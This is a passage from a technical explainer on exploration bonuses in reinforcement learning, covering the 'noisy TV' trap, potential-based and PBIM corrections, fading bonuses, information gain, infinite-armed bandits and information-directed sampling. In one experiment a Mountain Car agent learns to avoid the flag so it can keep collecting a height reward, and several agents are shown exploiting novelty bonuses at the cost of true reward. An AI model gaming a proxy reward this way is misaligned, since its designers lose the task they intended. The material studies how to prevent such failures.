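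The test used eight states in a row, numbered 0 to 7. The agent starts at state 0, and the only true reward is at state 7. It can move left, move right or watch television. Watching sends the agent to state 1 or 2 at random if it is already in one of them, and has no effect elsewhere. Each episode lasts eight steps, so the agent has little time to spare if it is to reach state 7.

The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, and occasionally acts at random. Its original bonus is η/2 times the distance between the state it predicted and the state it reached. While it watches television, its prediction is off by one state half the time, so the bonus averages η/4 per step. When η was 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch television and earned almost no true reward.

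The repaired agent did not get trapped and reached the reward sooner than an agent without any bonus. Each potential also helped on its own. The results are averages over 20 runs.

However, the researchers chose the unfamiliarity values by hand: 0 for the starting state, 1 for states 1 to 3, and 3 for states 4 to 7. With γ = 0.95, flipping between states 1 and 2 gives a reward of −0.05 per step, while moving from state 3 to state 4 gives 1.85. The values represent a network that has already learned to recognise the states near the start, but they also happen to increase towards the reward. The experiment therefore shows that the repair can work with a suitable measure of unfamiliarity, but it does not show that a trained network would provide one.

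The same repair would reduce the value of an infinite TV. Suppose each unseen picture has a potential of 0.05 and the familiar squares have a potential of zero. The agent receives about 0.05 for turning to the television, and each further new channel reduces the total by 0.0005. If the agent watches forever, the total comes to zero. With an ordinary bonus of 0.05 per new channel, it would be 5.

An agent that stores a separate value for every state may never learn that the pictures are worthless. By Wiewiora's result, it behaves as if every unseen picture started with a value of 0.05. Revisiting a picture would correct this estimate, but on an infinite TV the agent never sees the same picture twice. It would still leave for a known goal worth 0.82. If it knew only of unexplored squares ten steps away, discounting would make them worth about 0.045, slightly less than the next channel. An agent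 whose network generalises between pictures could escape by learning that they are all worthless.

Lidayan and colleagues also suggest periodically refreshing the fixed set of transitions, for example with those the agent predicts worst. If a television shows endless card games, this could fill the set with transitions from new games and renew the reward for learning them.

### Levers, slot machines and a car

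The paper's other three experiments also use potentials with a natural upper limit.

In the first, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent pulls it. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. Over 32 runs, agents with this bonus tried more levers on average than agents that relied on random choices, and they learned to pull the correct lever every time. With γ = 0.9, the bonus is −10 per pull once the agent has tried all the levers. This cancels the reward of 10, but it applies equally to every lever, so the correct one is still the best choice.

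For comparison, the researchers rewarded variety in the agent's last ten pulls. The reward was ten times the entropy of those pulls, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If entropy is measured with natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row would earn about 23 per pull, more than the 10 for pulling the correct lever. The agent kept switching between the correct lever and others, so it earned less true reward.

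The second experiment tests the lifetime theorem by training an agent to learn. Each task has two slot machines, one that pays 90% of the time and one that pays 10%, and the agent gets ten pulls to find the better one. An outer algorithm improves the agent's strategy across many tasks. Early in training, the strategies switched machines too much, so the researchers used a bonus that discouraged exploration. The potential was the number of pulls on the first machine that paid out, reset to zero after the tenth pull.

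With this bonus, the outer algorithm found good strategies sooner and still reached the best one. When the researchers used the number of pulls directly as a reward, the agent learned to stay with the first machine that paid, even if it was the worse one and had paid by luck. The results, averaged over ten runs, support the theorem, but the experiment did not test a reward for novelty.

The third experiment uses Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley has to build up speed by first driving up the opposite slope. It loses 1 point per step until it reaches the flag or runs out of time after 200 steps. The researchers tried three bonuses, again over ten runs:

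- A reward for distance from the valley floor made the car climb further early in training, but it later learned to avoid the flag so that it could keep collecting the reward.
- A potential equal to the current distance from the valley floor did not create this trap, but it didn't help the agent learn either. The researchers suggest that the penalty for rolling back down may explain this.
- A potential equal to the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, helped the agent reach the flag sooner.

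The greatest distance works well here because the researchers knew that climbing either slope was useful. This distance also cannot exceed the width of the valley. None of the four experiments contains an infinite TV or any other source of novelty that could raise the potential forever.

### From theorems to neural networks

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, describes the lifetime theorem as an exact guarantee and the episode theorem as an approximate guarantee that holds eventually. It does not independently confirm either guarantee for deep neural networks. It also notes that such theorems show when a bonus is safe but not when it helps.

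Many agents store their experiences and train on them again later, which makes this reward harder to use in practice. Suppose a stored move raised the number of visited states from 10 to 11, earning 0.99 × 11 − 10 = 0.89, and the count has since reached 60. If the program updates only the potential after the move, the reward becomes 0.99 × 60 − 10 = 49.4, and the terms no longer cancel. Updating both potentials avoids this error, but the agent then has to learn from rewards that keep changing.

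In theory, adding the same constant to every potential should not affect which policy is best, but according to the review, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that doing so measurably changed how well shaping worked with neural networks.

### Taking the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues propose a different way to make bonuses cancel, called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). PBIM gives the agent ordinary bonuses during the episode. At the last step, it subtracts all the bonuses the agent has accumulated, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains.

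If an agent watches 50 new channels for 0.05 each, the discounted value of the bonuses is 1.97. PBIM cancels this by deducting about 3.2 at the end, which is more than 1.97 because discounting makes the late deduction count for less. Watching then has no net value, however many channels there are, so the designer does not need a cap.

Lidayan and colleagues object that PBIM is unsuitable for a bonus that represents information. What the agent learned about a maze remains useful in the next episode, but PBIM takes back the whole reward for learning it. On an infinite TV, taking back the reward is an advantage because the information has no use.

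The late deduction may also be hard to learn from, since the agent has to connect it with choices made many steps earlier. Forbes and colleagues therefore developed a more general method that can spread the deductions over the episode, as long as they cancel every bonus by the end. Both methods assume that a bonus does not depend on the agent's later actions. In two small grid environments, the methods prevented agents from settling on poor policies and in some cases sped up learning.

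The 2026 review reports that these corrections were less successful in Montezuma's Revenge, where they did no better than training without a bonus, whereas the 2025 method kept the benefit of the original bonus. That method adjusts the bonus so that it cannot make an action look better than one with a higher estimated true return. But until the agent has found some true reward, its estimates give it no reason to prefer the maze to the television.

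### Fading bonuses and separate explorers

A simpler way to limit the total reward is to reduce the bonus's weight β during training. Forbes and colleagues describe PIES, a 2022 method that lowers β until it reaches zero. From then on, the agent trains on the true reward alone, so the bonus can no longer change which policy is best.

The agent in the earlier example leaves the infinite television for a known goal once the bonus falls below 0.0082. If β falls steadily from 0.05 to zero over 10 million steps, this happens after about 8.4 million steps. If β halves every million steps, it happens after about 2.6 million. In either case, the agent eventually stops watching, regardless of the number of channels.

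If the novelty bonus runs out before the agent finds the goal, the agent has none left to help it search. A quick decline may end exploration too soon in a large maze, while a slow one lets the television distract the agent for longer. A 2022 method by Chen and colleagues automatically raises the bonus's weight in tasks that need more exploration and lowers it in others. Forbes and colleagues note that this method needs additional networks and training steps, and does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

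Designers can also train the final policy without the bonus. Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe two methods from 2021 that train one policy to explore and another to exploit what the agent has found. If the second policy trains only on the true reward, it gets no bonus for watching television.

The exploring policy still has to learn from a bonus that changes as the counts rise, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues warn that the extra policy makes training more complicated and possibly less stable. The exploring policy can also still get stuck at an infinite TV, and the other policy then has almost no experience of the maze from which to learn the way to the goal.

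## Rewarding useful information instead of new states

Capping the novelty reward or reducing its weight over time limits how much an agent can earn from it, but the agent still gets as much reward for a useless new state as for a useful one. Another approach rewards the agent for what it learns. This keeps it from seeking out random static, but it can still collect useless facts endlessly. Some methods therefore reward only information that could improve the agent's decisions.

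### Information gain in bits

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, measure information gain by how far an observation shifts the agent's beliefs. If a hypothesis has probability p before the observation and p′ after it, the gain is

Σ p′ log₂(p′/p),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses and the result is in bits.

In the earlier example with two corridors, the agent has two hypotheses about where the reward is, each with a probability of ½. A map raises one probability to 1 and lowers the other to 0, a gain of 1 bit. A sign that is right 90% of the time raises one probability to 0.9, a gain of 0.53 bits.

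Static leaves both probabilities at ½, because every pattern is equally likely whichever corridor holds the reward. The gain is therefore zero, but a reward for surprise would be large. A random pattern on a grid of 8 by 8 squares is one of 2⁶⁴ possibilities, so its surprise is 64 bits.

The gain from a single observation can be misleading. If a sign that is 90% reliable points left and an equally reliable one then points right, the agent's beliefs return to ½ each. It knows no more than at the start, but it has received a reward of 0.53 bits for the first sign and 0.74 for the second. Sun and colleagues prove that the gains do add up correctly on average, when the agent plans ahead and doesn't yet know what it will observe.

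The average total information gain is also limited, because an agent cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. With two equally likely hypotheses, the limit is 1 bit. The agent cannot use up this amount by watching static.

### An endless supply of facts

The cap disappears if the agent has an unlimited amount to learn. Suppose each channel of an infinite television permanently shows either a cat or a dog, with equal probability. The first view of each channel gives the agent 1 bit of information. With a weight of 0.05 per bit and γ = 0.99, watching forever is worth 5, as it was with the count-based bonus, and the agent ignores the goal worth 0.82.

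Repeated observations of one thing provide less and less new information on average. Sun and colleagues consider a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The information that T tosses provide about this chance grows only like the logarithm of T. The table compares the expected total information, in bits, from tossing one such coin repeatedly and from tossing a new coin each time.

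| Tosses | The same coin | A new coin each time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 2,787 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 278,652 |

Sun and colleagues also imagine an endless list of slot machines, in which later machines have more possible outcomes and so reveal more on the first pull. If new machines become available quickly enough, the total information gain is infinite even with discounting. They conclude that the total is meaningful only if the environment's information content, or the speed at which it grows, is limited. However, an agent can still get stuck when the total is finite. The agent with the cats and dogs never leaves, even though one bit per step has a finite discounted value.

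Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, prove a related result about active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions by their expected reward plus the information it expects from them. They measure regret, the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. In one environment, an agent learning which observations go with each of its internal categories prefers a worse action because that action produces many distinct observations. Over K episodes, its regret grows in proportion to K if there are at least 2K + 2 states. The supply of new observations can therefore be finite if it outlasts the training. For 1,000 episodes, 2,002 states are enough.

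After N visits, the information that another visit gives about where an action leads shrinks as 1/N. Using this information gain as a bonus can therefore make an agent stop exploring too soon, just as a count-based bonus of 1/N can, and the agent may permanently abandon the best action after an unlucky start. Kandemir and Çelikok fix this by using the square root of the information gain, suitably scaled. However, when the reward function stays the same, the guarantee for their agent is no better than what visit counts can achieve.

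### The alarm and the display

In Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine, every observation is one of only four labels, 0 to 3. A count-based bonus still leads the agent to play with a random display instead of inspecting the alarm, because of how often each label appears.

After the first observation, display and alarm readings alternate. If the agent has inspected, the display always reads 0. If it plays, its buttons and a coin toss determine the label. In both modes the alarm reads 1 when it rings and 0 otherwise. The bonus for a label is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of times the agent has already seen it.

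An agent that inspects sees at most two labels other than 0 in its whole life: the answer at the start and the ring of the alarm. Nearly all its bonus comes from a single label, so over H steps it earns roughly 2√H. An agent that plays and keeps pressing the same button sees 0 about half the time and two other labels about a quarter of the time each. It earns roughly

2√(H/2) + 2 × 2√(H/4) ≈ 3.4√H.

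The answer about the alarm doesn't affect this comparison, because it earns the same bonus as any other label the first time it appears.

Viteri and colleagues prove their result for H ≥ 64 steps by showing that inspecting earns at most 2√H + 2 and that playing can earn at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. At 64 steps, these bounds are 18.0 and 18.3. The actual totals are further apart, at about 16 and 23, so the preference for playing begins at a smaller H, and 64 is just a convenient number for the proof.

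A novelty bonus can therefore fail even without an endless supply of unique states. With four labels the bonus does fade, but it fades faster for the agent that inspects. In a maze, an agent could return to what it had missed once the bonus was small, but here the first choice is permanent, so even a temporary attraction is enough to make the agent miss the answer.

### Where information gain succeeds and where it ties

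A reward for information gain leads the agent to inspect. Viteri and colleagues assume that the alarm never rings with probability ½, rings at the first alarm reading with probability ¼, at the second with probability ⅛, and so on. The agent's initial uncertainty is 2 bits. These are the expected amounts it has learned, in bits:

| Alarm readings so far | After inspecting | After choosing to play |
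|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 1.59 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The agent that inspects has gained more information at every stage, so inspection maximises information gain over any fixed number of steps and for any discount factor between 0 and 1. But if the designer sums the gains over infinitely many steps without discounting, both choices total 2 bits, and the agent has no reason to prefer inspection.

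The tie arises because silent readings are also evidence. After ten of them, the agent that plays gives a future ring a probability of about 0.1%, and its average uncertainty keeps falling towards zero, although it can never rule out a later ring. Viteri and colleagues prove that such ties cannot occur when there are finitely many possible environments and the agent gives each a probability above zero. In that case, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has a higher undiscounted information gain.

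The way a designer measures the change in beliefs also affects which action earns more reward. In another of their examples, one action reveals four unknown bits at once, while the alternative reveals only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is higher for the first action, at 4 bits to 3 without discounting. A reward equal to the total absolute change in probabilities is higher for the alternative, at 3 to 1.875, because it counts each separate shift in belief.

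### A score for evidence

Viteri and colleagues propose a score that avoids these failures. It starts from a list of experiments the agent could have carried out from the beginning. For each one, it measures how accurately the results can be simulated from the agent's actual history, in whichever possible environment makes this hardest. The score is 1 minus a weighted average of the errors. They prove that a policy that gathers strictly better evidence than another always gets a higher score.

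Sometimes no policy can achieve a perfect score. Suppose there are two unknown bits, and reading either one prevents the agent from reading the other. The agent can reproduce one experiment exactly but has to guess the result of the other, with an error of ½. If these were the only two experiments and had equal weights, the score would be 0.75 whichever bit the agent read. If one bit mattered more, the designer would have to give its experiment a larger weight.

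The score is hard to use in practice. The researchers prove that no algorithm can calculate it accurately for every computable policy, even in an example with two simple environments. They tested a simplified version by direct calculation, without any learning, on 22 small sets of environments. It did better than a reward for squared changes in belief on 18 sets, worse on two and equally well on two. An earlier test had produced no wins, and the researchers do not claim that the method is better in general.

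The score, like the criterion behind it, measures evidence rather than reward, so an agent could still raise it by watching another channel of cats and dogs. The tests also measured how well one could simulate other experiments from the agent's history, not how much true reward the agent earned.

### Infinitely many slot machines

Methods that aim at value start from the true reward. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines, called arms, whose average payoffs the agent doesn't know. If the agent adds a margin of uncertainty to its estimate of each arm's average payoff, as with the classic count-based bonus, an untried arm has an unlimited margin, so the agent tries every arm once before it repeats any.

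With ten arms, this takes ten pulls. With infinitely many arms, the agent never pulls any arm twice. If the arms' averages are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it earns an average of 0.5 per pull forever, even if it has already found an arm that pays 0.99. Its regret after n pulls is n/2.

Carpentier and Valko, in *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits*, trace the problem of bandits with infinitely many arms back to work by Berry and colleagues in 1997. They describe a trade-off that ordinary bandits don't have. Sampling more arms makes the agent more likely to have a good one among them, but makes it harder to learn accurately which of them is best.

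A known fix limits how fast the agent tries new arms. When the arms' average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent tries a new arm at step t only if it has tried fewer than √t arms so far. Otherwise it chooses among the arms it has already tried. After 10,000 steps it has tried about 100 arms, and after a million about 1,000.

A rough calculation explains the square root. The best of K arms falls short of 1 by about 1/K, so pulling it n times loses about n/K in reward. Trying K arms loses an amount of reward roughly proportional to K. The sum K + n/K is smallest when K = √n.

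The general rule depends on how common good arms are. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) states the usual assumption, which is that the chance of a new arm averaging more than 1 − x is roughly proportional to x^α for some positive number α. (The literature calls it β, the symbol used here for the size of a bonus.) The agent then tries a new arm only if it has tried fewer than

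t^(α/(α+1)).

Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret after n pulls grows no faster than n^(α/(α+1)), and no algorithm can achieve a lower rate. In the table, the chance is assumed to be exactly x^α.

| α | Chance that a new arm averages more than 0.99 | Arms tried in a million pulls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 100 |
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

As *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) explains, a smaller α makes high averages more likely, so the agent needs fewer arms. But the designer has to know or estimate α. If the arms were channels that never gave any reward, the assumption would be false and every pull of a new arm would be wasted.

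The same limit would keep an agent from spending all its time on new channels. After 10,000 steps with α = 1, it would try a new channel on about 0.5% of its steps. However, pulling an arm once samples its reward directly, while an unexplored corridor may lead to a reward only after many more steps. Limiting all new states would therefore slow the agent's search of the maze as much as it reduced television watching.

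### Deciding what to learn

Unlike the bandit rule, which limits how many things an agent tries, another group of methods limits what it tries to find out. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, argue that information is a means to reward rather than an end in itself, so an agent should weigh the effort of acquiring particular bits against how much they contribute to reward.

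Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling makes this comparison at every step. Devraj, Van Roy and Xu (2021), in *A Bit Better?*, describe the quantity that it aims to minimise, called the information ratio:

(expected regret)² / information gain.

The ratio is low if an action gives up little reward or provides a lot of information. In the original version, the information gain covers everything unknown about the environment, including irrelevant facts.

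Suppose an agent has two arms, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0, and doesn't know which is which. It can also watch television, which gives no reward but provides 8 bits of information about card games with each new channel. Pulling an arm has an expected regret of 0.5 and reveals 1 bit, so its ratio of squared regret to information is 0.25. Watching a new channel has a regret of 1 and a lower ratio of 1/8, or 0.125, so it looks better.

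Information-directed sampling can also choose at random between actions. Here, watching with a probability of 5/7 gives the lowest ratio, so the agent watches 2.5 channels on average before it pulls an arm. That pull reveals which arm pays, and the agent stops watching because pulling the paying arm has no regret. With 1,000 bits per channel, it would watch about 500 channels first. The television delays this agent but does not trap it, and the delay grows with the amount of useless information.

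Giving the agent a learning target removes the delay. *Gaussian Imagination in Bandit Learning* (2022) describes a target as a collection of facts about the environment that the agent might aim to learn. The information ratio then counts only information about the target. If the target is which arm gives a reward, the card games provide zero bits of information about it, and the agent pulls an arm immediately.

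The target can also be a choice that isn't the best. *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* (2021) calculates targets using rate-distortion theory, which studies the fewest bits needed when some error is acceptable. Finding the single best of 1,024 equally promising arms takes 10 bits. Finding any one of the best 128 takes only 3, because the agent doesn't need the 7 bits that would tell those 128 apart.

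No finite number of bits can identify the best of infinitely many arms. But finding an arm in the top 1% takes only log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however many arms there are. An agent that accepts such an arm therefore has a finite amount to learn, even if the environment is infinite.

As the agent learns, the method uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to recalculate the target from the agent's current beliefs. It then uses information-directed sampling to choose actions that reveal something about the target. The designer must supply the initial beliefs and decide how much loss to accept, but doesn't have to specify the target by hand.

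### The cost of knowing what matters

The main objection to all these methods is that the value of information is usually too hard to calculate. An agent would have to consider every sequence of actions and observations that might follow, and how it would act after each. Sun and colleagues' exact method for planning ahead has this problem even though it maximises only information. The computation it needs is proportional to the number of actions times the number of observations, raised to the power of the number of steps. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, the agent would have to consider about 10¹⁶ sequences to look 10 steps ahead, and about 10³² to look 20 steps ahead, which is the distance to the goal in the earlier example.

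The agent also needs prior beliefs about what might be useful. Suppose that, at the junction with two corridors, an unknown share of the television's channels show the map. In the earlier example, another channel was worth watching only if its chance of showing the map was above about 5%. If the agent begins by treating every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance that the next channel shows the map after m useless ones is 1/(m + 2), so an ideal agent leaves after 18 useless channels.

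The agent might instead start out believing that half the channels show the map, with as much confidence as if it had already seen 100 maps in 200 channels. It would then watch about 1,760 useless channels before leaving. If it is certain that no channel shows the map, it never looks, so it misses the map if there is one. An agent that values information correctly therefore stops watching the infinite television unless its beliefs are extreme, but how soon it stops depends on the starting beliefs someone chose for it.

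Even an ideal agent may not find the best policy. Lidayan and colleagues point out that such an agent explores only when it expects exploring to increase its return. The caterpillar in their example stays on its weed if it discounts the future heavily, so it never learns whether the bush is better.

One reply is that an agent can act on uncertainty about reward without planning through every future observation. Lu and colleagues describe an agent with several neural networks, each trained to estimate the true reward that follows from every action. The agent picks one network at random, follows its estimates for a while and then picks again. It explores when the networks' estimates differ, so if they all learn that television brings no reward, the agent stops seeking new pictures. If the networks don't generalise between pictures, one of them may still predict a high reward for each new channel.

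Prior beliefs can also come from experience. In Lidayan and colleagues' framework, the prior is the range of tasks that the agent will face. In their experiment with two slot machines, they trained an agent's strategy across many such tasks, so nobody had to write down which information was worth gathering. This works only if the training tasks resemble the later ones. For example, an agent trained in mazes where screens never show maps would have no reason to look at a screen that did.

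Kandemir and Çelikok partly defend seeking information that isn't tied to one task. If someone can choose each new goal after seeing the agent's data, a method that measures only its uncertainty about the value of the current goal can lose a nearly constant amount of reward per episode. Their repaired information-seeking agent avoids this because its exploration doesn't depend on the goal. The same applies to an agent that sets its own goals. But the upper limit they prove for the repaired agent's regret is proportional to the number of states it distinguishes, so the limit is infinite if every channel of an infinite television counts as a separate state.
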